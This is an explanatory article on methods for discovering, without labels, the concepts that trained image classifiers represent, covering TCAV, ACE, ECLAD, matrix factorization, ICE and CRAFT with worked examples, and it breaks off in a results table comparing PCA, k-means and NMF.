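# Unsupervised discovery of concepts learned by trained neural networks

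## What does it mean to discover a network's concepts without labels?

Unsupervised concept discovery is a family of methods for studying trained neural networks. A network computes long lists of numbers as it turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output. The methods search these lists for patterns that recur across many inputs and that a person may be able to recognise, such as stripes, wheels or faces. Researchers do not specify these patterns in advance. Most early work was on image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, and researchers later extended the approach to language models.

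### Layers, activations and directions

GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, is a convenient example because several groups have examined it closely. It sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, and "zebra" is one of the classes. The network is a stack of layers, and each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and passes it on. The numbers that a whole layer produces for one photograph are the layer's activation. If the layer has *m* neurons, the activation is a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the activation space, with one coordinate for each neuron.

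In an image network, the neurons also form a grid over the picture, with the same set of channels at each position. A layer with a 14 by 14 grid and 500 channels gives 98,000 numbers for the whole photograph, or 500 for each of 196 positions. Researchers work with both. Schwalbe (2022) points out in *Concept Embedding Analysis* that patterns are hard to locate in the picture from whole-image information, while the numbers at a single position correspond to a particular patch.

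Some neurons are easy to understand on their own. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and a neuron deeper in the network that responds to dog heads in any pose. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not picking up a subtle feature they all share. Because of polysemantic neurons, one can't discover the network's concepts just by going through its neurons one at a time.

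The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than the layer has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three concepts as vectors of length 1, 120 degrees apart. When an input contains only the first concept, the activation has a dot product of 1 with the first vector and −½ with each of the others, so replacing negative values with zero gives the right answer. When two concepts occur together at full strength, the dot products with their vectors both fall to ½. The arrangement works as long as concepts rarely occur together, but no coordinate corresponds to just one concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that behave this way. They expected superposition to carry over to real models but were much less sure about the geometry. *From Approximation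 to Emergence* (2026) notes that the architecture fixes the coordinate axes while training chooses the concept directions, so the directions need not line up with individual neurons.

The way layers connect is another reason to look for directions instead of neurons. Each neuron in the next layer computes the dot product of the activation with its weights, so it can measure how far the activation extends along one direction in a single step. If the activations of striped photographs extend further along some direction than those of other photographs, that direction can represent stripes, and the distance along it can represent how strongly stripes are present. A vector that represents one concept is called a concept vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that many of the directions researchers have found respond to a single pattern much more cleanly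 than individual neurons do, and that some affect the model's behaviour.

A region of activation space can also represent a pattern. If the activations of striped patches cluster together, the cluster represents stripes and its centre serves as the concept vector. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov et al., 2024) distinguishes direction-based from cluster-based concepts.

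*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that it is still an assumption that one direction is enough to represent one concept. Some researchers have dropped this assumption. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Concept Activation Regions, which allows a concept to occupy a region with a curved boundary. It sometimes finds a strong link between a class and a concept where a linear method finds a weak one, which its inventors attribute to their more powerful classifier. However, a flexible classifier can pick out information that the next layer has no simple way to read, and Lee and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods make the association between concept and activation harder to interpret.

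### Testing for a concept that a person supplies

The older approach starts from a concept a person already has in mind. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) asked whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. In their method, the researcher runs a set of striped images and a set of random ones through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector for stripes is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary in activation space and points towards the striped side.

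Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) then uses this vector to compute a score for a class. For each photograph in the class, the researcher computes the dot product ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*, which is the slope of the class score *h* as the activation *a* moves along the concept vector *v*. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs with a positive slope, meaning those whose class score rises when the activation moves towards the concept.

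Any two sets of images, even random ones, will produce some vector, so a single score proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. At one layer, the test removed "dotted", which had received a high score for zebras. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important for zebras. The score still counts only the sign of the slope, so a concept that slightly raises the network's zebra output for every zebra photograph can score as high as one that dominates the decision.

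Labelled testing works well when people already know which concepts to test for. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. The candidate concepts were signs that doctors already look for, so the researchers only had to test them. Aneurysms scored relatively high for level 1, although they indicate a more severe grade, and the network often mistook level 1 for level 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at level 1.

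For most tasks no such list exists. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, gave two reasons for searching instead of testing. The space of possible concepts is unlimited, and in some settings it is not even clear what belongs in it. And people may query the wrong concepts, because their own expectations decide what they think to ask about. (Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, was also an author of this one. The earlier paper had already suggested finding concepts automatically as a next step.)

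The second reason is illustrated by neurons that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, which respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth, blurry texture on the other. They called these high-low frequency detectors and think they help the network find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background. The idea is simple once explained, but the researchers had not anticipated it, and it is hard to see how anyone would have collected example images for it beforehand.

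Labelled testing also depends on which examples a person collects. Poeta and colleagues report a comparison of concept vectors for the same word, trained on different image collections. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag", and below 0.1 on average. Discovery removes the need to choose examples for each concept, but it still depends on the data because it cannot find a pattern that is missing from the photographs.

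### The two steps of discovery

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main methods for images share two steps, concept extraction and importance estimation. In the extraction step, the researcher runs a set of inputs through the network up to a chosen layer, collects the activations, and looks for a set of concept vectors, called a dictionary, that together describe them. Each activation is described by coefficients that give the strength of each concept vector in it. Methods differ mainly in the rules for these coefficients. Clustering allows each activation one concept, matrix factorization lets several concepts add up, and a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, selects a few from a large dictionary.

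The second step is importance scoring, which measures how much each of the *k* concepts affects the output. TCAV also works here, using a discovered vector instead of one learned from labelled examples.

The steps are separate because extraction usually uses only the activations, not what the rest of the network does with them. A background texture that appears in thousands of photographs can therefore produce a clear concept vector even if the class score hardly depends on it. Some methods combine the steps. Poeta and colleagues describe one that chooses concepts from which the network's predictions can be recovered.

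Before running anything, the researcher has to make several choices, and these affect what comes out.

Different layers carry different kinds of pattern, so the choice of layer affects which concepts a search finds. When Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers at each layer, colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while objects became easier to separate in the higher layers. A search in an early layer will tend to return colours and textures. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and chose a late one as a compromise between textures and objects.

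The data may come from one class or from all of them. With a single class, a method that looks for variation can miss what the images have in common. Fel and colleagues give the example of dog photographs that all contain a head. The head contributes little to the differences between photographs, so principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, may miss it. Heads are easier to detect in a mixed collection, where only some photographs contain them. But a single class makes it easier to see what matters for one decision.

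The unit of analysis is the piece of input that gets its own activation, such as a segment cut from an image, a position in the layer's grid, or a word in a text. The choice of unit limits what the search can find. For example, a search over small patches will not return "two wheels at the same height", because no patch contains both wheels.

The number of concepts is the hardest choice to justify. With too few, the method merges unrelated patterns, and with too many, it splits one pattern into several. Ghorbani and colleagues obtained separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores. These look like duplicates to a person. The researchers left open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or the method should have merged them.

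### What a discovered concept should satisfy

A search will always return something, so researchers need a standard for judging the result. Ghorbani and colleagues said that a precise definition of "concept" is not easy to give and listed three desirable properties instead:

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings. A single pixel fails this. A patch of fur may pass.
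- Coherency, or coherence: the examples look alike to people and differ from the examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the presence of the concept is necessary for the correct prediction of the class.

The definition of importance is stricter than the TCAV score that the same researchers used to measure it. A positive slope shows that more of a concept would raise the class score, but the network might still recognise the class without the concept. Showing that the concept is necessary requires removing it and checking whether the prediction fails.

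They did not claim that the list was complete, and later work added two requirements. One is completeness, the share of the network's behaviour that can be recovered from the discovered concepts alone. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that importance is not enough, because a method may return several concepts that are mildly related to a prediction and miss the one that mainly drives it. Each concept would look acceptable, but the explanation as a whole would be wrong.

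The other requirement is stability, which Fel and colleagues measured by checking whether a method returns the same concepts from different subsets of the data. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that training a sparse autoencoder on the same activations with a different random seed can also give a very different set of concepts. This matters most to people who want to change a network's behaviour through its concepts. If two runs produce different vectors for the same concept, strengthening that concept will change the network differently depending on which run's vector is used.

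### Naming what the search finds

The word "unsupervised" describes only the search. The network usually learned from labelled images, and a search within one class needs the class labels to gather its images. The search produces a set of vectors, each with the inputs that match it best. A person or another model must still look at these inputs and decide what they have in common. Lee and colleagues also note that unsupervised methods avoid labelling at the start but still need people to label the concepts at the end.

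People can name the same concept differently even when the examples are clear. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe one group of image segments in a word, 19 wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions are reasonable, but they lead to different predictions about whether a photograph of someone seen from behind would fit the group.

Other patterns may have no name, and researchers disagree about whether to call them concepts. Schwalbe defines a concept as something that natural language can describe, which excludes nameless patterns. Poeta and colleagues include clusters of similar samples that the network has learned, whether or not they match a concept that people have defined. The broader definition suits discovery better, because a search limited to existing words would miss the unexpected patterns that discovery is meant to find.

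In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts and that researchers should coin new words for the machines' concepts. They demonstrated this on language models with one new word that controls the length of a response and another that makes responses more varied. The results are useful, but English can already express both ideas, so it remains open whether the approach works in the harder case, where people have never put the pattern into words.

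A pattern without a name may also be a mistake. Ghorbani and colleagues occasionally found groups of segments that did not seem to belong together. They could not tell whether the method had grouped the segments badly or whether the segments were similar in some way that the network detects but people do not see.

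## How does clustering image segments find visual concepts?

Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds concepts by cutting photographs into segments and grouping the segments that a network represents similarly. Given a trained classifier and some photographs of one class, it returns groups of segments, each with a score for how much the group matters to that class. Several later methods keep this outline and change one or two steps.

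### The steps of ACE

The researchers ran ACE on Inception-V3 for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using 50 training photographs from each. Fifty were enough because TCAV works with as few as 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and a class's concepts probably appear in many of its photographs.

ACE first divides each photograph into superpixels, small regions of similar neighbouring pixels, using a fast algorithm called SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering). According to *Region-Based Representations Revisited* (2024), SLIC starts from a grid of points and clusters the pixels around them, so that the regions follow the boundaries in the image. ACE runs SLIC at three resolutions, for 15, 50 and 80 segments, because a concept may be a whole object, a part or a texture. This gives 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 per class. Neural networks trained for segmentation would produce more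 meaningful segments, but they were slower and most could not work at several resolutions.

Next, ACE measures how similar the segments are. It resizes each segment to Inception-V3's input size, pads it with grey, runs it through the network and records the activation at a late layer, "mixed_8". Earlier research had found that the distance between two late activations is a good measure of how alike two images look, so the network can replace a person sorting the segments by hand.

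ACE then groups the activations into 25 clusters using k-means. The algorithm assigns each activation to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers also tried an algorithm that sets the number of clusters itself, but it typically produced 30 to 70, which they then had to merge.

Some segments in a cluster don't belong there, so ACE keeps only the 40 nearest to each centre. It also removes whole clusters that are small or come from too few photographs. In the police van class, for example, asphalt appears in almost every photograph and forms a large cluster, which ACE keeps. Segments of grass from a single photograph can form a tight cluster because they resemble each other, but that cluster has little to do with police vans in general.

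The last step computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the examples of the concept. This step is needed because the earlier filters don't measure whether a concept matters to the network. The asphalt cluster passes them because it is coherent and common, but the researchers found that asphalt was not important to how the network recognizes police vans.

### What ACE found in ImageNet

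Many results matched what people would expect. The word "Police" on the side of the vehicle was important for recognizing police vans. For carousels, ACE separated lights, poles and seats into different concepts, and the lights mattered more than the seats. People could reliably pick out a segment that did not belong to a group, and the few incoherent groups never ranked among the five most important for a class.

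More surprisingly, the most important concept for the basketball class was the players' jerseys, which ranked above the ball. The researchers inspected 50 of the class's training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. A network can do well on images like these by responding to jerseys, and the training data contains few examples from which it could learn that a jersey without a ball is not basketball.

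The ranking is good evidence that jerseys influence the network, although a TCAV score doesn't show that the network would fail to recognize a basketball photograph without them. Someone choosing concepts by hand would probably have tested balls, hoops and courts first.

ACE treats each class separately, so it does not show whether two classes share a concept. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) then clustered concepts across classes. This second round grouped white fur from the white wolf class with white fur from the Samoyed class, which helps explain why a network might confuse the two.

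### Segments are unlike the training images

Inception-V3 was trained on whole photographs, so a wheel surrounded by grey is unlike the images it learned from. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, object that ACE's resizing distorts shapes and discards information about size, while the padding adds noise. The padding colour often affects the network too. Two segments could therefore be in the same cluster because their outlines against the grey are similar, and the concept vector could partly represent the padding.

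The HU-MCD method avoids padding the input by passing a mask through the network with the image and, at each layer, dropping values that depend only on hidden pixels. The network then behaves roughly as if the input had an irregular shape.

The edges of a segment are difficult to mask because convolutions there cover both visible and hidden pixels. The masking technique that Grobrügge and colleagues adapted fills the border with an average of nearby visible pixels, but around a tightly cut car tyre this would erase the tyre's shape. They therefore start masking only after the first layer, which lets the network use a narrow band of the surroundings. They shrink masks that cover more than a quarter of the image, because the same band around a background would reveal the outline of the object in front of it. They describe this solution as pragmatic but imperfect.

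*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) instead trains a new classifier on cut-out segments, so that the segments it is given resemble its training data. This doesn't help explain an existing network. The method also scores each segment against concepts chosen in advance, so it does not discover new ones.

### Mixed segments and discarded outliers

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, so the wheel cluster may include a segment that contains part of a wheel and some asphalt. That segment then shifts the cluster's centre slightly towards asphalt.

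HU-MCD partly solves this. It still puts each segment in one cluster, but it then represents each cluster by a small subspace spanned by several directions and measures how much of a segment's activation lies in each subspace. A segment can then contain a lot of "wheel" and a little "asphalt".

ACE can also lose concepts when it removes outliers. With 25 clusters and 40 segments in each, it keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, or 14%. Less of the image content is lost than this percentage suggests, because segments from the three resolutions cover the same pixels. But ACE does not measure how much of the network's information the remaining segments capture, and it is likely to drop a concept that decides the prediction in only a few photographs.

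HU-MCD keeps track of what is missing. It splits the last hidden activation φ into one part for each of the *k* concepts and a remainder that no concept covers:

φ = φ₁ + … + φₖ + φ_rest

The class score is a weighted sum of the entries of φ, so the contributions of these parts add up to the score exactly. If the remainder contributes a lot, the concepts leave out something important. In one illustration by Grobrügge and colleagues, the concepts had a completeness of 0.66, so about a third was left over. They report that on ImageNet, people understood HU-MCD's concepts better than those from earlier methods, and its importance scores matched the network more faithfully.

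### Clustering activations without a segmenter

A more basic objection is that SLIC limits what can become a concept before the network is involved. It divides images mainly along changes in colour. If the network responds to a pattern that crosses such a boundary, there may be no segment containing the whole pattern.

*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) removes the segmenter. It runs each whole photograph through the network and collects the activations from several layers. Deeper layers have coarser grids, so ECLAD enlarges every grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation. It joins the activations from all these layers at each pixel into one vector. K-means groups the vectors into clusters, and each cluster is a concept. To locate a concept in a new photograph, ECLAD marks the pixels whose vectors are closer to that concept's cluster centre than to any other.

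ECLAD also replaces the TCAV score with its own. For each pixel, it computes *g* · *d*, where *g* is the gradient of the class score with respect to the same activations. It averages this product over the concept's pixels in photographs of the class, then subtracts the average for the other photographs. The score therefore depends on the size of the effect as well as its sign, and the subtraction is meant to discount patterns that affect every class alike.

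The researchers tested ECLAD on synthetic images in which they knew the right answer. In one set, images of class A contained the letter A, images of class B contained the letter B, and all images contained a plus sign. A good method should find the letters and give the plus sign an importance near zero. On one trained network the results were:

| Method | Letters found | Plus sign | Other results |
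|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAD | A and B | Found, importance near zero | Unrelated concepts scored low |
| ACE | B only | Found | Several concepts were random background patches, some with high importance |
| ConceptShap | B only, as two concepts | Not found | Some unrelated concepts scored as important |

(ConceptShap learns a small set of concepts from which the network's predictions can be recovered. A network can separate the two classes by looking for B alone, so ConceptShap had no need to keep A.)

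Posada-Moreno and colleagues repeated the comparison with five network architectures, 20 random seeds and several datasets. ECLAD's importance scores were better in most cases. Its concepts were about as close to the true shapes as ACE's, but ACE's were closer where the shapes had clear boundaries. This makes sense because SLIC follows edges, while activations can spread out or shift away from the pixels that caused them. The test assumes that each network learned the features the researchers intended, which is reasonable for simple letters but much harder to justify for photographs.

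In a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, the three most important concepts ECLAD found were tiny aneurysms, fatty deposits known as exudates, and thin blood vessels. Doctors use the first two as signs of the disease.

ECLAD addresses some of the objections to ACE. It needs no padding and discards no outliers. Because it uses several layers, the choice of any one layer matters less, but the researcher still chooses which layers to combine and how many clusters to make. Each pixel still belongs to only one concept.

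The original importance score also required a lot of computation. It needed one evaluation of the network for every combination of concept and class, or 10,000 per photograph for ten concepts and ImageNet's thousand classes. In *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023) introduced a score that needs only one evaluation, and used it to examine networks that inspect textiles, carbon-fibre parts and solar panels.

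A more recent method, *CFM* (2026), also works without a segmenter. It uses a sparse autoencoder to compute concept coefficients for each image patch, then upsamples them to every pixel. Unlike ECLAD's clustering, it allows several concepts at the same pixel.

### Superpixels from the network's own activations

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, kept superpixels but computed them from the classifier's activations. Like ECLAD, their method joins activations from several layers and clusters them with k-means, but it usually does this for one image at a time. The clusters divide the image into regions that the network represents differently.

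In a photograph of a monkey, the white tail got its own region, which was in the same cluster as the white fur on the animal's back. SLIC divided the open water around a ship into a grid, but the activation-based method did not.

Another photograph showed a person next to a car. The classifier was trained on STL-10, whose ten classes don't include people. SLIC outlined parts of the person, but the activation-based method put the person in the same regions as the car's wheels. Boubekki and colleagues took this as a sign that the network did not treat the person as relevant.

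Other results make this conclusion less certain. The person got her own region with ten clusters, or with five clusters and a different combination of layers. K-means also starts from random centres, and two runs with the same settings divided the car photograph differently. The network clearly has some information that separates the person from the car, but whether she appears as a region depends on the settings.

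The researchers also clustered activations from all the bird images together. One cluster contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, but also a watermark. This is a useful warning that the network may associate the watermark with birds. It also shows a drawback of following the network's activations closely, because a person would not see a watermark and a bird's head as examples of the same concept.

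### Replacing SLIC with Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a network trained to outline whatever object a user marks with a point or a box. To segment a whole image, it can take a grid of points and keep the best outlines. *Region-Based Representations Revisited* notes that these outlines can overlap and leave some pixels out, whereas SLIC assigns every pixel to exactly one segment.

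In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) used SAM's segments to explain individual predictions. Their method scores each segment by its Shapley value, the average change in the class probability when the segment is added to different combinations of the others. Estimating this with the original network took more than 24 hours for one image, so they trained a small substitute for each image that reuses the original network's last layer. This cut the time to about four minutes.

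To test the scores, they revealed the segments of an image one by one, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the class probability rose. On ImageNet their method scored 83.4, and the best of the older methods, which used superpixels, scored 76.6. They also tried removing segments, where lower scores are better, and their method's lead was small (23.8 against 25.3). Their method differed from the older ones in both its segmenter and its scoring, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from SAM. In a separate test, six graduate students compared explanations for 200 images, and a majority preferred the SAM-based one for 137 of them.

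Explain Any Concept does not group segments across images, so it can show that the train in one photograph was important, but not that the network has a pattern for trains in general. HU-MCD adds this step by clustering SAM's segments from many photographs. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. This is less arbitrary than always using 25, but a varied class could easily have more concepts than a typical photograph has segments.

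Better segments make a measurable difference in related work. *SPiXSeg* (2026) outlines objects by selecting superpixels, so its accuracy cannot exceed that of the best possible selection. Replacing the segments from SAM 3.1, a newer version of SAM, with ordinary superpixels lowered this limit by about 9 points. However, *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that SAM's automatic mode tends to produce fragmented and redundant outlines, and got better ones by using superpixels to choose the starting points. Sun and colleagues also saw signs that SAM works less well on some kinds of image.

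The objection that the segmenter decides what can be a concept still applies to SAM. SAM would probably outline the person next to the car even if the classifier did not distinguish between them. Its segments are easier for people to recognise, but they reflect what SAM learned about objects rather than what the classifier learned.

*SAM 3* (2025) can find every object that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". Using it that way in place of SLIC would require a person to think of each concept first, which discovery was meant to avoid.

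## What does matrix factorization add to clustering?

K-means has to count a patch that shows a dog's fur against a lawn as either fur or grass, while matrix factorization can describe it as an amount of fur plus an amount of grass.

### One equation, four constraints

Fel and colleagues showed that the common extraction methods all try to solve the same equation as closely as possible:

A ≈ UVᵀ

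Here A is a table of activations, with one row for each of *n* patches and one column for each of *p* channels. V is the dictionary and has the *k* concept vectors as its columns. U contains the coefficients, with one row per patch and one column per concept. For a single patch with activation *a*, the equation becomes

*a* ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

so the activation is approximately a weighted sum of the concept vectors. Every method looks for the U and V that make the squared differences between A and UVᵀ as small as possible. The methods differ only in which U and V they allow:

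- K-means sets one coefficient per patch to 1 and all the others to 0. The sum then reduces to one concept vector, the centre of the patch's cluster.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular to each other and to have length 1. The coefficients can take any value, including negative ones.
- Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every number in U and V to be zero or positive. Concepts can add to an activation but never subtract from it.
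- A sparse autoencoder computes the coefficients with a small neural network and limits how many of them can differ from zero for any one activation. It places no restriction on the concept vectors.

Without a constraint, the equation has infinitely many solutions. If U and V fit well, one can replace the concept vectors with mixtures of them, adjust the coefficients to compensate, and get the same product. The reconstruction error is therefore the same for "fur" and "grass" as for two blends of fur and grass. Which pair a method finds depends on its constraint, so the choice of method greatly affects the concepts.

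### An example with fur and grass

Suppose a layer has three channels and the network represents fur as (2, 0, 1) and grass as (0, 3, 1). The table shows four patches, their coefficients from NMF with two concepts, and their activations as reconstructed by k-means with two clusters.

| Patch | Activation | NMF coefficients (fur, grass) | Rebuilt by k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (2, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | (1.5, 0, 0.75) |
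| Grass | (0, 3, 1) | 0, 1 | (1, 3, 1.5) |
| Fur and grass | (2, 3, 2) | 1, 1 | (1, 3, 1.5) |
| Faint fur | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.5, 0 | (1.5, 0, 0.75) |

NMF rebuilds all four activations exactly. Apart from the lengths of the vectors, this is also its only exact solution, because any other pair of vectors would either contain a negative number or fail to rebuild one of the pure patches. (When the data has no pure patches, NMF may have several equally good solutions.)

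K-means groups the mixed patch with the grass patch, the closest of the other three. The centre of the grass cluster is then (1, 3, 1.5), which contains half the fur vector, so k-means reconstructs even the pure grass patch with fur in it. A third cluster would solve the problem here, but k-means needs a new cluster for every combination of concepts. With ten concepts, the pairs alone would need 45 clusters, whereas NMF would need only ten vectors.

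PCA usually starts by subtracting the average activation. Its first component is then roughly (−0.17, 0.96, 0.23). This component is mostly grass, but its signs on channels 1 and 2 are opposite, so adding more of it also removes some fur. PCA still rebuilds all four patches exactly with two components. With only the first, it rebuilds the fur patch as (1.53, −0.03, 0.76), and a layer that replaces negative values with zero could never produce the −0.03.

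### Deep Feature Factorization

In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) applied NMF to the activations of a trained image network. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. They preferred NMF to PCA because PCA's positive and negative entries cancel each other out, which makes its individual components hard to interpret.

The method runs *n* images through the network and takes the activations at a deep layer. Each position in the layer's *h* by *w* grid becomes one row of the matrix A, so A has *n* × *h* × *w* rows. After the factorization, the researcher puts the coefficients of one concept back into their grid positions. This gives a heatmap for each image, showing where the concept is present and how strongly.

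When the method used one concept for photographs of a gymnast, that concept covered most of her body. With two, it separated her midsection from her limbs. With three, it also separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth concept covered the beam. Her legs kept the same concept in different poses, which suggests that the network represents them similarly regardless of position. The method also found consistent parts in photographs of the pyramids and the Taj Mahal, although ImageNet has no class for either, and it could work with as few as five images.

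The heatmaps are coarse because deep layers have small grids. Collins and colleagues measured how well a single concept's region overlapped with the whole object, with 100 being a perfect match. After an extra step to sharpen the edges, the score was 76 for elephants but only 51 for the Taj Mahal, compared with 75 and 89 for an older method designed to outline objects. The concepts therefore show what the network treats as similar more reliably than they show exactly where an object ends.

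### ICE and the class score

Deep Feature Factorization doesn't measure whether a concept affects the network's output. ICE, which Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, adds this measurement. It also applies NMF at every position in the network's last grid of activations, using images from one class.

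In a network such as ResNet50, only two operations remain after that layer. The network averages the activations over all positions, then takes a weighted sum of the result for each class. Both operations are linear, so the class score splits exactly into one contribution per concept and a remainder, as in HU-MCD:

class score = ū₁(v₁ · *w*) + … + ūₖ(vₖ · *w*) + r̄ · *w* + *b*

Here ū₁ is the average coefficient of the first concept over the image, *w* contains the class's weights, r̄ is the average part of the activations not captured by the concepts, and *b* is a constant. The product v₁ · *w* is the first concept's importance for the class, which is the same for every image.

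Suppose the four patches above make up one image and the weights for "dog" are (1, 0, 0.5). Fur then has an importance of 2.5 and grass has an importance of 0.5. Their average coefficients are 0.625 and 0.5, so fur contributes 1.56 to the score and grass contributes 0.25. Grass is almost as prominent in the image as fur, but it matters much less to the decision.

This exact split works only at the last layer. At earlier layers, the operations that follow are not linear, so a concept's importance varies from image to image. ICE then measures importance as the average slope of the class score along the concept vector, as in TCAV.

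The word "invertible" in the name refers to mapping coefficients back to activations. One can rebuild an activation from its concepts, pass it through the rest of the network, and check how much the prediction changes. ACE doesn't allow this because it discards many segments and records only which cluster each remaining one belongs to. When Zhang and colleagues ran this check, PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was the worst.

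### CRAFT and its crops

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) returned to analysing pieces of images, as ACE does, but replaced the segments with random rectangular crops. It enlarges each crop to the network's input size and averages the crop's activations over all positions, so A has one row per crop. Crops need no grey padding, and they resemble many networks' training images, since developers now routinely train on cropped images.

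CRAFT collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. If CRAFT used only correctly classified images, it might miss the concepts behind the network's mistakes.

ICE uses the same concept vectors at every position, and shuffling the rows of A doesn't change the concept vectors, so two positions with the same activation get the same coefficients. Fel, Picard and colleagues criticised ICE for working at individual positions, which they said makes grass at the top of an image a different concept from grass at the bottom. But the factorization would separate the two only if the network itself represented them differently. In a deep layer, though, the activation at one position depends on a large area of the image, so a "grass" position may also carry information about a dog next to it. A crop that contains only grass doesn't have this problem.

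To find the concepts in a new image, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild the image's activation. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) used a simpler calculation in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, the dot product of the activation with each concept vector. This is faster, but when the vectors overlap, a patch can score on a concept it doesn't contain. In the example, fur and grass both use channel 3, so a pure fur patch gets a grass score of 1, compared with 10 for a pure grass patch. CRAFT's calculation gives the fur patch a grass coefficient of zero.

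### Splitting a concept in an earlier layer

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) is called recursive because it can split concepts that are hard to understand. A classifier has to separate its classes by the last layer, and activations from the same class become more alike as they approach it. Patterns that were distinct in earlier layers can therefore merge into one confusing concept.

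When this happens, the researcher takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the concept, records their activations at an earlier layer, and runs NMF on those to get sub-concepts. The researcher can repeat the process on any sub-concept. CRAFT split one concept for the parachute class into three this way. In tests, people found the sub-concepts at least as easy to recognise as the original concepts.

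This makes the choice of layer less final than in ACE or ICE. The researcher still has to decide which concepts to split and how far back in the network to go, and both decisions depend partly on what looks sensible to a person.

### A heatmap for each concept

ICE and Deep Feature Factorization get their heatmaps directly from the coefficients at each position. CRAFT averages over positions before the factorization, so its coefficients show that a crop contains fur but not where the fur is. To recover the location, CRAFT has to compute how the fur coefficient would change if each pixel changed slightly.

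Ordinary backpropagation can trace an activation back to the pixels, but the coefficients come from an optimization procedure that may take many steps. A standard matrix formula could compute them instead, but it could produce negative coefficients, which aren't allowed.

CRAFT uses implicit differentiation, which needs only the final coefficients, not the steps that produced them. At the best solution, each coefficient is either zero or at a point where a small change no longer reduces the error. These conditions relate the coefficients to the activation, so differentiating the conditions shows how the coefficients respond to a small change in the activation.

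For the mixed patch in the example, the slopes of the fur coefficient with respect to the three channels are about 0.41, −0.06 and 0.18. Adding more fur, (2, 0, 1), therefore raises the coefficient by 1. Adding more grass, (0, 3, 1), leaves it unchanged because the negative slope on channel 2 cancels the effect of channel 3. CRAFT combines these slopes with ordinary backpropagation to apply standard heatmap methods to one concept at a time.

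In one case, ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap showed which areas mattered but not why. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. The second heatmap was on the astronaut's trousers. The names are the researchers' own, but the crops and heatmaps give a plausible account of the error. (CRAFT ranks concepts by Sobol indices, which measure how much the output varies when the coefficients change at random.)

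### How PCA, k-means and NMF compare

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods in the last layer of three image networks, EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, on 10 ImageNet classes. The averages for ResNet50 were:

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
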